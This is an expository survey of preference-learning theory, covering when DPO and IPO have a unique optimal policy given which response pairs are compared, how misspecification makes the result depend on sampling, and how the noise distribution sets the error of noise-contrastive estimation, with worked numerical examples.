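If a perfect Bradley-Terry judge labels the pairs, DPO has the same optimal policy no matter how often each pair appears, as long as every pair of responses has some chance of appearing. Real datasets usually contain only a handful of responses to each prompt, so they fall far short of this condition. Whether DPO still has a single optimal policy then depends on which responses the pairs connect.

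### Chains of comparisons

Unlimited judged comparisons between responses A and B determine the difference between their rewards. If other pairs compare B with C, adding the two differences gives the difference between A and C, even if A and C are never compared directly. The comparison graph for a prompt has a point for each response and a line between any two that can appear as a pair. Without further assumptions about the reward, comparisons determine the difference between two responses' rewards only if a chain of lines joins them.

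If chains of pairs connect all the responses, one constant remains free, and it does not affect the policy. If the pairs leave the responses in separate groups, each group has its own free constant, and changing one of them moves probability between groups.

Take four responses with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$. Suppose the pairs only ever compare A with B and C with D. The better response in each pair wins 73 per cent of the time, so DPO learns that B should be 2.7 times as probable as A, and D 2.7 times as probable as C. All three of these policies fit perfectly:

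| Policy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimal policy | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.644 |
| Equal probability for each group | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Most probability on A and B | 0.242 | 0.658 | 0.027 | 0.073 |

If each response has its own adjustable score, plain gradient descent from the reference policy ends at the policy with equal groups. Each update raises one score in a pair and lowers the other by the same amount, so the starting point determines how probability is divided between the groups.

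If we also compare B with C, C wins 73 per cent of the time, so C must be 2.7 times as probable as B, and only the optimal policy fits. Any other pair with one response from each group would also work. Connecting $n$ responses takes at least $n-1$ different pairs, so the four responses here need only three of the six possible pairs.

In each comparison in the chain, either response must also have some chance of being chosen over the other. Suppose the chosen responses come from a source that writes only C and D, and the rejected responses come from a source that writes only A and B. The graph is connected, but C and D are always chosen over A and B. The loss keeps falling as their margins grow, and it approaches zero however the model divides probability between C and D.

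A judge who never makes mistakes causes a similar problem. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies datasets in which the chosen response is the best of $N$ samples and the negative is the worst, or a random other one, from the same batch. The better response wins every time, so an unrestricted reward model can always lower its loss by increasing the margins. Drawing the negative independently of the batch solves this, because the negative is then sometimes the better response. These are ordinary source-labelled pairs, and the reward learned from them ranks responses in the same order as the true reward.

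Some variants of DPO have more unknowns to identify. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses scores that subtract a known margin from each reward difference and divide the result by an unknown scale for the prompt. Separating the scale from the rewards requires comparisons that form a closed loop rather than a chain. Adding the scores around a loop from A to B to C and back to A cancels the reward differences and leaves only the known margins divided by the scale. This determines the scale unless the margins cancel too.

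### Azar and colleagues' condition

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a formal condition for a single answer. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(h_\pi(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad h_\pi(y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}.$$

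Here $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$, and $h_\pi$ is DPO's margin divided by $\beta$. IPO therefore trains toward a fixed margin, while DPO keeps increasing the margin between two responses if one of them always wins.

Suppose both responses in each pair come independently from a distribution $\mu$. Azar and colleagues prove that the expected loss has exactly one minimum if $\mu$ and the reference policy can produce the same set of responses, and the search is limited to policies that can produce that set too. Writing $s(y)$ for the logit of a response, the score that a softmax turns into a probability, the curved part of the loss is

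$$\sum_{y,y'}\mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2.$$

The only change that leaves this sum at zero is adding the same number to every logit, which does not alter the policy.

Azar and colleagues also show that the solution is not unique if $\mu$ misses a response. In the earlier example, every pair compared B with C, so the data did not determine the probability of A.

Independent sampling pairs every response with every other, but uniqueness only requires the graph of pairs to be connected. If it is, the sum is still zero only for a constant shift when $\mu(y)\mu(y')$ is replaced with the frequency of each pair. The same argument works for DPO when its loss has a finite minimum, because the logistic loss is also strictly convex in the margin.

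*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a related result for its own preference loss. The loss has one minimum and no other point where gradient descent could get stuck, provided that every pair can occur, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and each response has its own parameter.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how the DPO loss leaves the policy partly undetermined when the pairs cover only some responses. One can take any policy that minimizes the loss, multiply the probabilities of all the covered responses by a common factor, and distribute the remaining probability among the other responses in any way without changing the loss. If the covered responses form several groups with no pairs linking them, each group can have its own factor.

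### Weak links and shared features

A graph can be connected and still leave some differences hard to learn. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) measures this difficulty with the connectivity degree. For any two candidate reward functions, consider the ratio of their disagreement on the compared pairs to their disagreement on the responses of interest. The connectivity degree is the smallest value this ratio can take. If it is zero, two reward functions can fit the pairs equally well and still differ on the responses of interest. The bound on estimation error is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

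When each response has its own reward parameter, the connectivity degree corresponds to the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, which is zero exactly when the graph splits into separate groups. In the four-response example, if the comparisons A–B, B–C and C–D each have weight one, the Fiedler value is 0.59. If B–C is a hundred times rarer than the other two, the Fiedler value falls to 0.010. The objective still has one answer, but a finite dataset contains little information about how the rewards of A and B compare with those of C and D.

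How connected the pairs must be also depends on which reward functions the model can represent. Suppose reward is linear in some features, and B's features lie exactly halfway between A's and C's. Comparing A with B then also determines the reward difference between B and C, even though C never appears in a pair. Language models also share parameters across responses, but in a much more complicated way, so they can extrapolate like this with no guarantee of being correct.

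Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity on four real preference datasets. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, using a language model's internal representations as features, and tested all four models on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
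| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF was no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF, despite having larger margins and almost four times the connectivity. The comparison covers only four datasets, which also differ in subject matter, so it gives modest support for connectivity as a predictor.

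### What the trained model might say

The uniqueness result assumes unlimited data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study what happens when the learned reward has some error. They compare DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate reward model on the same offline pairs, then optimizes the policy on new responses that the policy generates. The reward model scores these online samples without human labels.

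Assume that the pairs come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that for every policy $\pi$ the method might produce, and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

If this holds and the implicit reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on reference responses, DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalized objective is at most proportional to $C\sqrt\varepsilon$. For language models, $C$ is enormous. With $10^{500}$ possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, so a policy that always gave that response would require $C\ge10^{500}$.

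Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without global coverage. In their example, the reference policy produces only two of three responses. A DPO policy can have implicit rewards slightly below the true rewards for those two, which leaves some probability for the third. With $\beta=0.1$ and an error of only 0.01 in each reward, the third response gets about 9.5 per cent of the probability. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity.

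A real softmax model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, though possibly large. Also, although a low DPO loss permits a policy like the one in the example, gradient descent may not find it.

RLHF needs only local coverage, meaning that the ratio stays bounded for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. RLHF can stay in that region because it measures the divergence on responses from the current model, while DPO restrains the policy only through the responses in its dataset. The proof also assumes that the learned reward is bounded. Without that bound, RLHF would fail on the same three-response example. If rewards stay between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the exact RLHF solution makes a response at most $e^{20}$, or about 490 million, times as probable as under the reference policy, which is far less than $10^{500}$.

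Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds this restraint to DPO. Each update computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs and estimates the KL divergence from a batch of fresh responses from the current model, which need no labels or reward model. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4 per cent. HyPO also reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49, but it still did worse than RLHF. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 per cent with DPO.

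HyPO leaves the rejected responses unchanged, so online samples can help without being among them. But a larger $\beta$ would also keep the model closer to the reference policy, so the benefit may come partly from stronger regularization.

A KL penalty can give an objective a single answer that is still wrong. In the example with two unlinked pairs, a small penalty selects the policy that gives each pair equal probability, because that policy is closest to the uniform reference policy. The optimal policy gives C and D a combined 88 per cent.

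### Responses that never appear in a pair

Pan and colleagues state a theorem that if a high-reward response cannot appear in the sampled pairs, a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. Their proof treats $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as an independent variable for each response and takes the gradient step in those variables. It ignores terms of order $\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and does not require the new probabilities to sum to one.

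A tabular softmax, with one logit per response, does enforce that requirement. The DPO loss has no gradient with respect to the logit of an unsampled response, so that logit stays fixed. Its probability can still change, because the softmax divides by a sum that includes the sampled responses. If a small update raises the chosen response's logit by $\delta$ and lowers the negative's by $\delta$, then for every unsampled response $y_h$

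$$\Delta\log\pi(y_h)\approx\delta\,\big(\pi(y_l)-\pi(y_w)\big).$$

This change is of the same order as the learning rate, so it is too large to drop from the proof. Unsampled responses become more probable when the negative is more probable than the chosen response, and less probable when the reverse is true.

Over a whole training run, the effect can be large. In the running example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose the pairs compare only A and B, and $\beta=0.1$. C's probability rises at first because A starts more probable than B. By the end of training, B has 99.5 per cent of the probability and C has fallen from 20 per cent to 0.4 per cent, even though C has the highest reward and the optimal policy would give it almost all the probability.

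Song and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on a simulated problem with 500 responses and no shared features, using pairs from only half of the responses. The average probability of the other half rose, which contradicts the theorem for a normalized model. The rise is puzzling because plain gradient descent from a uniform reference policy should lower the probability of unsampled responses. It spreads the sampled logits around an unchanged average, which increases the softmax sum. The optimizer or the starting policy may explain the difference.

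Pan and colleagues also state, in Proposition 4.2, that a gradient step raises a sampled response's probability if its true average win rate against its opponents in the data exceeds the rate the current model implies, lowers it if the true rate is smaller, and leaves it unchanged if the two are equal. For a tabular softmax, this is true of the logit, but normalization can again change the result for the probability. Suppose all three pairs of A, B and C are equally common and training starts from the reference policy, which implies that every response wins half the time. B beats A 73 per cent of the time and loses to C just as often, so its average win rate is one half and its logit does not move. But its probability rises, because A starts with half the total probability and loses more than C gains.

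Kim, Bai and colleagues derived nearly the same rule and tested it on a language model with a single pair. The probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable because the two share parameters in the model.

### What each source connects

On-policy sampling meets Azar and colleagues' condition in principle, because a softmax gives every response some probability. Common sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens remove this guarantee. Even without those settings, a response with probability one in a million has only about an 18 per cent chance of appearing in 200,000 samples from the same prompt, and developers usually draw far fewer. Long responses almost never repeat, so keeping only the best and worst of several samples usually leaves one isolated pair per prompt. Only shared parameters can then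 connect the responses more widely. On-policy pairs do cover the responses the model currently tends to give, and this coverage can shift as the model changes over repeated rounds.

An offline dataset can include good responses that the current model would rarely generate, but its coverage is fixed, so it may contain nothing about responses that become common during training. Using several responses per prompt helps only if the pairs connect them. For example, two separate pairs leave four responses in two unconnected groups, while three suitable pairs can connect all four.

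Mixing data sources can add links between regions, depending on what the developer mixes. Suppose A and B are typical of the model being trained, and C and D are typical of an offline dataset. Mixing whole pairs, as SIMPLEMIX does, supplies comparisons of A with B and of C with D. If the sources rarely overlap, this is close to the unlinked example, and the comparisons contain little direct information about which source's responses are better. Tülu 3's on-policy pairs instead compare a response from the model with one from the pool, which supplies the missing link. Those pairs need a judge to decide which response is better, because if every offline response were labelled as chosen and the sources never overlapped, training would push the margins between the two groups up without limit.

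## When the assumptions fail, sampling changes the answer

With judged pairs, how often each comparison appears does not affect DPO's optimal policy, as long as the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the policy can represent any set of probabilities. Real judges and language models only approximate these conditions. When the conditions fail, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters fits the process that produced the data. There may still be a single optimal policy, but it depends on the distribution the responses were sampled from.

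### The weighted best fit

Suppose someone fits a straight line to points on the curve $y=x^2$. Least squares gives a slope of 1 if the x-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. Each line is the best fit to its own data, and more points from the same ranges will not make the slopes agree. If the curve were a straight line, both ranges would give the same slope.

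Pukdee and colleagues prove the equivalent result for preferences. Suppose the pair $\{a,b\}$ appears with frequency $m_{ab}$, $a$ truly wins with probability $p_{ab}$, and the model gives it a probability of $q_{ab}$. Up to a constant, the expected Bradley-Terry loss is

$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} m_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\|\,q_{ab}\big),$$

where the KL divergence compares two weighted coins. If some policy makes every term zero, the weights $m_{ab}$ have no effect on the optimum. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and the weights determine the best compromise. The same happens in NCE, whose classifier loss is a similar sum over points $u$ with weights $p_d(u)+\nu\,p_n(u)$. The guarantee that any noise distribution with enough coverage will do therefore requires a model that can fit the data exactly.

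An exact fit is impossible if the policy cannot express the true reward. There is still a right answer, but DPO may miss it. An exact fit is also impossible if no reward explains the judge's choices, and then the right answer depends on which comparisons one cares about.

### A policy that cannot express the reward

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example in which DPO makes a model worse even with unlimited data and a perfect Bradley-Terry judge. Three responses, A, B and C, have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy is uniform. The trained policy has only one parameter, $\theta$:

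$$\pi_\theta(A)=\frac{1}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(B)=\frac{e^{\theta}}{Z},\qquad \pi_\theta(C)=\frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z},\qquad Z=1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}.$$

Raising $\theta$ makes B more probable and C less probable, so the policy can't favour both of them over A by the right amounts. With $\beta=1$, the margin of B over A is $\theta$, and the A–B pairs fit best at $\theta=1$. The margin of C over B is $-2\theta$, so the B–C pairs fit best at $\theta=-0.5$. The A–C pairs fit best at $\theta=-2$. DPO fits a single $\theta$ to all the pairs, so the result is a compromise between these three values that depends on the number of comparisons of each kind.

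| Comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 50, 5, 5 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.895 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 1.17 |

When A–B pairs are much more common than the others, DPO correctly learns that B is better than A. But it can raise B's probability only by lowering that of C, the best response, so the expected reward falls below its starting value. With equal numbers of all three pairs, C becomes the most probable response. If B–C and A–C pairs are equally common, the expected reward falls whenever A–B pairs are more than about 3.65 times as common as either.

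The choice of source can easily produce such an imbalance. If both responses in each pair come independently from a source that produces A and B 10/21 of the time each and C 1/21 of the time, A–B pairs are ten times as common as A–C or B–C pairs. A dataset written by models that rarely produce the best response would have this kind of imbalance.

Coverage does not prevent the failure. Every pair occurs, and no policy can make a response more than three times as probable as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues prove a guarantee under global coverage, but it also requires the implicit reward to be accurate, which is impossible for this policy.

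Sampling from the current policy would help here. If both responses in every pair came from the latest $\pi_\theta$, training would settle at $\theta\approx-0.87$, with an expected reward of 1.36. That is close to the best $\theta$ for the KL-penalized objective, which is about $-1.00$ and gives an expected reward of 1.42.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that online sampling does not always help. They construct a problem in which the policy class is too small and online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with PILAF, a sampler designed to make DPO's updates follow the KL-penalized objective. RLHF reaches the best available policy in that problem because its reward model can represent the true reward. If the reward model is also too limited, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

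Even with billions of parameters, a language model's policy class may not be large enough. Shi and colleagues point out that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model, which scores a finished response. The policy has to choose the first token with the right probability, which depends on the rewards of all possible continuations and on how likely the reference policy is to write them.

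In tests with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF with a perfect reward model beat online DPO when the researchers froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy and restricted the reward model instead. To save memory, developers often restrict the policy in a similar way, by training only some layers or a small adapter.

### AuxDPO and its cost

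Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a constraint, these numbers could absorb the whole reward and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only values of $\delta$ that, used as rewards, would leave the policy unchanged in a small RLHF step from the reference policy.

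In the example, rewarding B increases $\theta$, rewarding C decreases it by the same amount, and rewarding A initially has no effect. The constraint is therefore $\delta_B=\delta_C$, with $\delta_A$ free. The adjustments can then account for the difference between A and the other two, but only $\theta$ can account for the difference between B and C. The true difference between B and C is 1, so $-2\theta=1$ and $\theta=-0.5$, however often each pair appears. The expected reward rises to 1.20.

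This is less than the 1.42 available because the constraint relies on an approximation around the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the RLHF solution when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near its starting point. In the example, with $\beta=1$, AuxDPO gains 0.12 of a possible 0.15 on the KL-penalized objective. Developers often set $\beta$ well below one, which weakens the guarantee further.

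AuxDPO adds $2n$ trainable parameters for $n$ pairs and needs the reference model's gradient for every response. Enforcing the constraint over a whole dataset is impractical for a large model, so the researchers penalized violations within each batch. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, memory use on six of them was about 82 GiB, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on MMLU-Pro questions instead, the scores were 46.6 with DPO and 52.0 with AuxDPO. These results show that AuxDPO can help, but not that it helped by correcting misspecification. Better evidence for that explanation comes from experiments on smaller models, where AuxDPO had a clear advantage when the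 researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter.

### Preferences that no reward explains

A population of judges can easily violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 60 per cent of judges think C is the best of three responses, 40 per cent think it is the worst, and 90 per cent prefer B to A. C then beats both A and B 60 per cent of the time. But under Bradley-Terry, if C beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats A 90 per cent of the time, C should beat A 93 per cent of the time.

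DPO still finds the best-fitting score for each response. At its optimum, each response's average win rate in the data equals the average implied by the fitted scores. This average is taken over opponents, so it depends on the distribution $\mu$ they were drawn from. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, if each response can have any score, the fitted scores rank responses by their win rates against $\mu$. Social choice theorists call this the Borda rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) derives the same ranking for data that include all pairs.

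IPO, the squared-loss method of Azar and colleagues, uses these win rates directly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, who are not the team behind InfoNCA, use its exact solution to study sampling. Let $P$ be the table of win probabilities, so that $(P\mu)_y$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a random draw from $\mu$. IPO maximizes the policy's average win rate against $\mu$, minus a KL penalty. This is the objective from which DPO starts, with the win rate in place of the reward, and it has the same kind of solution:

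$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(\beta P\mu).$$

Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, equal to $1/\tau$ in the notation of Azar and colleagues. A larger $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy, which is the opposite of its effect in DPO.

The table shows the results of applying both methods to the example with a uniform reference policy. One source often produces A, the weakest response, and the other rarely does. IPO uses an inverse temperature of 10, and DPO uses $\beta=1$ in its usual sense.

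| Source of both responses (A, B, C) | Win rates (A, B, C) | IPO policy (A, B, C) | DPO policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.36, 0.68, 0.58 | 0.03, 0.71, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.54, 0.34 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.32, 0.48, 0.54 | 0.07, 0.33, 0.60 | 0.18, 0.36, 0.46 |

Both rows use the same judges and unlimited data. C's win rate minus B's is $0.1-0.4\mu_A$, so C ranks first when A makes up less than a quarter of the samples. Above a quarter, B ranks first because it beats A so often. Both methods rank by win rate, so the order changes at the same point for both.

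Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO solution is the same for every $\mu$ that can produce all the responses if and only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For the "only if" part, a policy that is optimal for every such $\mu$ must be optimal for one that almost always samples two particular responses. The loss then depends almost entirely on that pair, so the policy's margin must match the pair's true win rate. The same holds for every pair, so a single set of scores gives all the win rates, which is the Bradley-Terry model. The proof assumes that the policy can represent any probabilities, and a small policy class adds a separate dependence on sampling.

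Independent source-labelled pairs always follow a Bradley-Terry model, so they avoid this problem, although their target still depends on the negatives. But if a developer pools two datasets of such pairs for the same prompts, with different sources in each, the chosen response carries information about which dataset the pair came from, and so about the rejected response. In general, no single Bradley-Terry reward then fits the pooled labels.

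### Which rankings survive

C is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others more than half the time. One might want any method to make such a response the most probable when the reference policy is uniform. Chen and colleagues prove that for every sampling distribution $\mu$ fixed in advance, some set of preferences has a Condorcet winner that IPO does not make the most probable.

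If $\mu$ can depend on the preferences, we can always choose it so that the winner ranks first. Sampling the winner almost all the time works, because the winner ties with itself while every other response wins less than half the time against it. When there is no single winner, a suitable $\mu$ can still rank every member of the Smith set above all other responses. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it.

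These results show that suitable sampling distributions exist, but a developer doesn't know the winner in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons. They also argue that a well-trained model already favours better responses, so its samples may be closer to a suitable distribution than uniform ones. In the example, any source that writes A less than a quarter of the time is good enough, even if it writes B far more often than C.

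Recovering a complete ranking is harder, because for some preferences with a consistent order from best to worst, no sampling distribution that includes every response makes IPO reproduce that order. IPO may need mostly strong opponents to rank the top two responses correctly and mostly weak ones to rank the bottom two.

IPO does preserve the order under every $\mu$ if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as $i$ beats $j$ and at least as often as $j$ beats $k$. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition. The preferences in the example do not, because C beats A less often than B beats A.

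Chen and colleagues built preference tables for four responses per prompt from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They found 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. These counts are weak evidence about how people compare responses, because the researchers calculated each win probability from the difference between two ratings and chose at random which quality to compare for each pair. Their experiments also left out tables that had a consistent order without being strongly transitive, like the one in the earlier example.

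### Stronger opponents, sharper policies

Sampling can also change how concentrated an IPO policy is without changing its ranking. Suppose a perfect Bradley-Terry judge compares responses A, B and C, with rewards of −3, 1 and 2. B and C both beat A at least 98 per cent of the time, so comparisons with A barely separate B from C, and direct comparisons separate them much better.

With a uniform reference policy and an inverse temperature of 10, IPO makes C 1.4 times as probable as B if 90 per cent of the samples are A and the rest are split equally, but about 8 times as probable if only 10 per cent are A. Chen and colleagues prove that, for strongly transitive preferences, shifting samples toward higher-ranked responses widens the gap between two responses if their win rates differ more against strong opponents than against weak ones. More precisely, the average difference against the top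 k opponents must be at least as large as the average against all opponents, for every k.

For DPO, they prove a weaker result about small changes in $\mu$. Moving toward uniform sampling, or sampling the lowest-scored response more often, reduces a weighted sum of the gaps between responses. They claim a strict decrease for every set of preferences, but this cannot be true for Bradley-Terry preferences, because their own theorem shows that sampling has no effect there. In the example with rewards of −3, 1 and 2, DPO with $\beta=1$ makes C 2.7 times as probable as B under either distribution.

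A sharper policy chooses the best response more reliably but gives less varied answers. If each trained policy supplies the next round's samples, these effects can build up. Chen and colleagues show that the policy may then oscillate or collapse onto one response.

### What "better identified" can still mean

Changing the source of responses can still improve identification by connecting responses that the old pairs left unconnected. Once all the responses are connected, switching to another source with full coverage changes which policy is identified.

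When the only problem is a small policy class, we can still say which of those policies is better, because the true reward and the KL penalty define a target that does not depend on sampling. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues, equal numbers of comparisons bring DPO closer to that target than the 50, 5, 5 split does. The improvement is a reduction in bias, because both datasets identify a single value of $\theta$.

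Without a true reward, the developer has to decide which opponents matter. IPO makes this choice explicit, because its objective is to beat responses from $\mu$. A developer has a reason to use the current model's responses if the new model is meant to beat that model, or responses from a range of competing models if it is meant to beat those. Neither choice gives a truer ranking of B and C in the example, since the ranking depends on the opponents.

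Another option is to learn the win probability of each pair without reducing it to a difference in scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Without the paper's KL penalty, the equilibrium in the example always chooses C, whatever the source of the data. If A, B and C instead beat each other in a cycle with equal margins, the equilibrium chooses each one third of the time.

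*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares Nash learning with RLHF and DPO when each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model. It measures the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. For Nash learning, this ratio grows in proportion to how sharply users' choices respond to utility, whatever the distribution of pairs. For RLHF and DPO with a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially or without limit, depending on which pairs the data contain.

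Nash learning defines a target that doesn't depend on sampling, but the estimate of that target still does. Munos and colleagues note that a preference model with limited capacity or data will be more accurate on the kinds of pairs that are most common in its training data.

A developer can check for misspecification by giving some pairs more weight and training again. If the Bradley-Terry model held and the policy could express the reward, the margins would change only through sampling and training error. A larger change would mean the choice of pairs affects the result, but it would not show whether the cause is the policy class or preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

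## How the noise distribution sets the error of NCE

When the model is correct and the noise covers the data, the choice of noise affects only the efficiency of NCE. A large-sample formula gives the error of the estimate, so we can look for the noise distribution that minimizes this error for a fixed number of samples.

### The score and the classifier weight

The earlier coin lands heads with probability $\theta=0.8$. This time the model is normalized, so tails has probability $1-\theta$ and $\theta$ is the only parameter to estimate. The score $g(u)$ is the derivative of the log-probability of outcome $u$ with respect to $\theta$. It is $1/\theta=1.25$ for heads and $-1/(1-\theta)=-5$ for tails, so a small change in $\theta$ moves the log-probability of tails four times as much as that of heads.

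The average squared score is the Fisher information $I_F$, here 6.25. Its inverse, divided by the number of data samples, is the Cramér-Rao bound. With 1,000 flips, the bound is $0.16/1000$.

Chehab and colleagues build on a theorem by Gutmann and Hyvärinen to write the error of NCE in terms of the noise distribution $p_n$, the noise-to-data ratio $\nu$ and the total number of samples $T$, data and noise together:

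$$\text{MSE}=\frac{\nu+1}{T}\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(I^{-1}-\frac{\nu+1}{\nu}\,I^{-1}m\,m^{\top}I^{-1}\Big),$$

$$m=\int g\,w\,p_d\,du,\qquad I=\int g\,g^{\top}w\,p_d\,du,\qquad w(u)=\frac{\nu\,p_n(u)}{p_d(u)+\nu\,p_n(u)}.$$

The trace adds up the errors of the separate parameters. The weight $w(u)$ is the probability that the best classifier assigns to a sample at $u$ being noise. Data samples contribute nearly all their information where noise is much more common than data, because $w$ is close to one there. As noise becomes rare relative to data, $w$ falls toward zero and each data sample contributes little, because the classifier already labels it as data with near certainty. The subtracted term is the reduction in error from fixing the numbers of data and noise samples in advance.

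If the noise distribution equals the data distribution, $w$ is $\nu/(1+\nu)$ everywhere and $m$ is zero, because the score averages to zero over the data. The error is then $(1+1/\nu)$ times the Cramér-Rao bound for the same number of data samples. *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (Pihlaja, Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) explains that maximum likelihood has random error only from the data sample, while NCE also has random error from the noise sample. With equal numbers of data and noise samples, the two contribute equally and the error is twice the bound. The factor approaches one as the number of noise samples grows.

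### The best noise is not the data

Researchers often assume that noise should resemble the data as closely as possible, since that makes the classifier's task hardest. Generative adversarial networks, which train a generator until a classifier cannot tell its output from real data, encourage this view. Chehab and colleagues show that it is wrong for NCE. When almost all samples are noise, the distribution that minimizes the error is

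$$p_n^{\text{opt}}(u)\;\propto\;p_d(u)\,\big\|I_F^{-1}g(u)\big\|.$$

With one parameter, this is the data density times the absolute value of the score. For the coin, heads gets $0.8\times1.25=1$ and tails gets $0.2\times5=1$, so the best noise is a fair coin, however biased the data coin is. The table shows the error for several noise coins as a multiple of the Cramér-Rao bound. These values are calculated from the formula.

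| Probability of heads under the noise | Error at ν = 1 | Error at ν = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.60 | 1.17 |
| 0.8 (same as the data) | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

If an outcome's score is zero, a small change in the parameters leaves its probability unchanged, so using noise samples to measure that probability more accurately does not help to choose between nearby parameter values. Outcomes with a large score distinguish between nearby values, and the classifier needs enough noise samples there to measure the density ratio well. The factor $p_d$ limits the noise samples placed on outcomes that have a large score but almost never occur.

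Chehab and colleagues state the same optimum for noise that is very close to the data. Their calculation keeps only first-order changes, but the distribution it produces is usually far from the data, so the result is better evidence about which direction to move the noise than about how far. In the coin example, if the noise starts out equal to the data, any small shift toward tails lowers the error.

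The same effect occurs with Gaussian data. Suppose the mean is known and the variance is unknown, there is one noise sample per data sample, and the noise must also be Gaussian with the same mean. Chehab and colleagues find numerically that the best noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. By the formula, its error is about 1.38 times the bound, compared with 2 times for noise with the same distribution as the data. Wider noise produces more samples in the tails, where a change in variance has a large effect on the density.

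If the unknown is the mean, the best Gaussian noise of the same width is centered to one side of the data, because the score is zero at the mean and grows in magnitude with distance from it. Either side works equally well. The gain is smaller here, since by the same formula a shift of 1.4 standard deviations lowers the error from 2 to about 1.85 times the bound, and a shift of 2 standard deviations brings no improvement.

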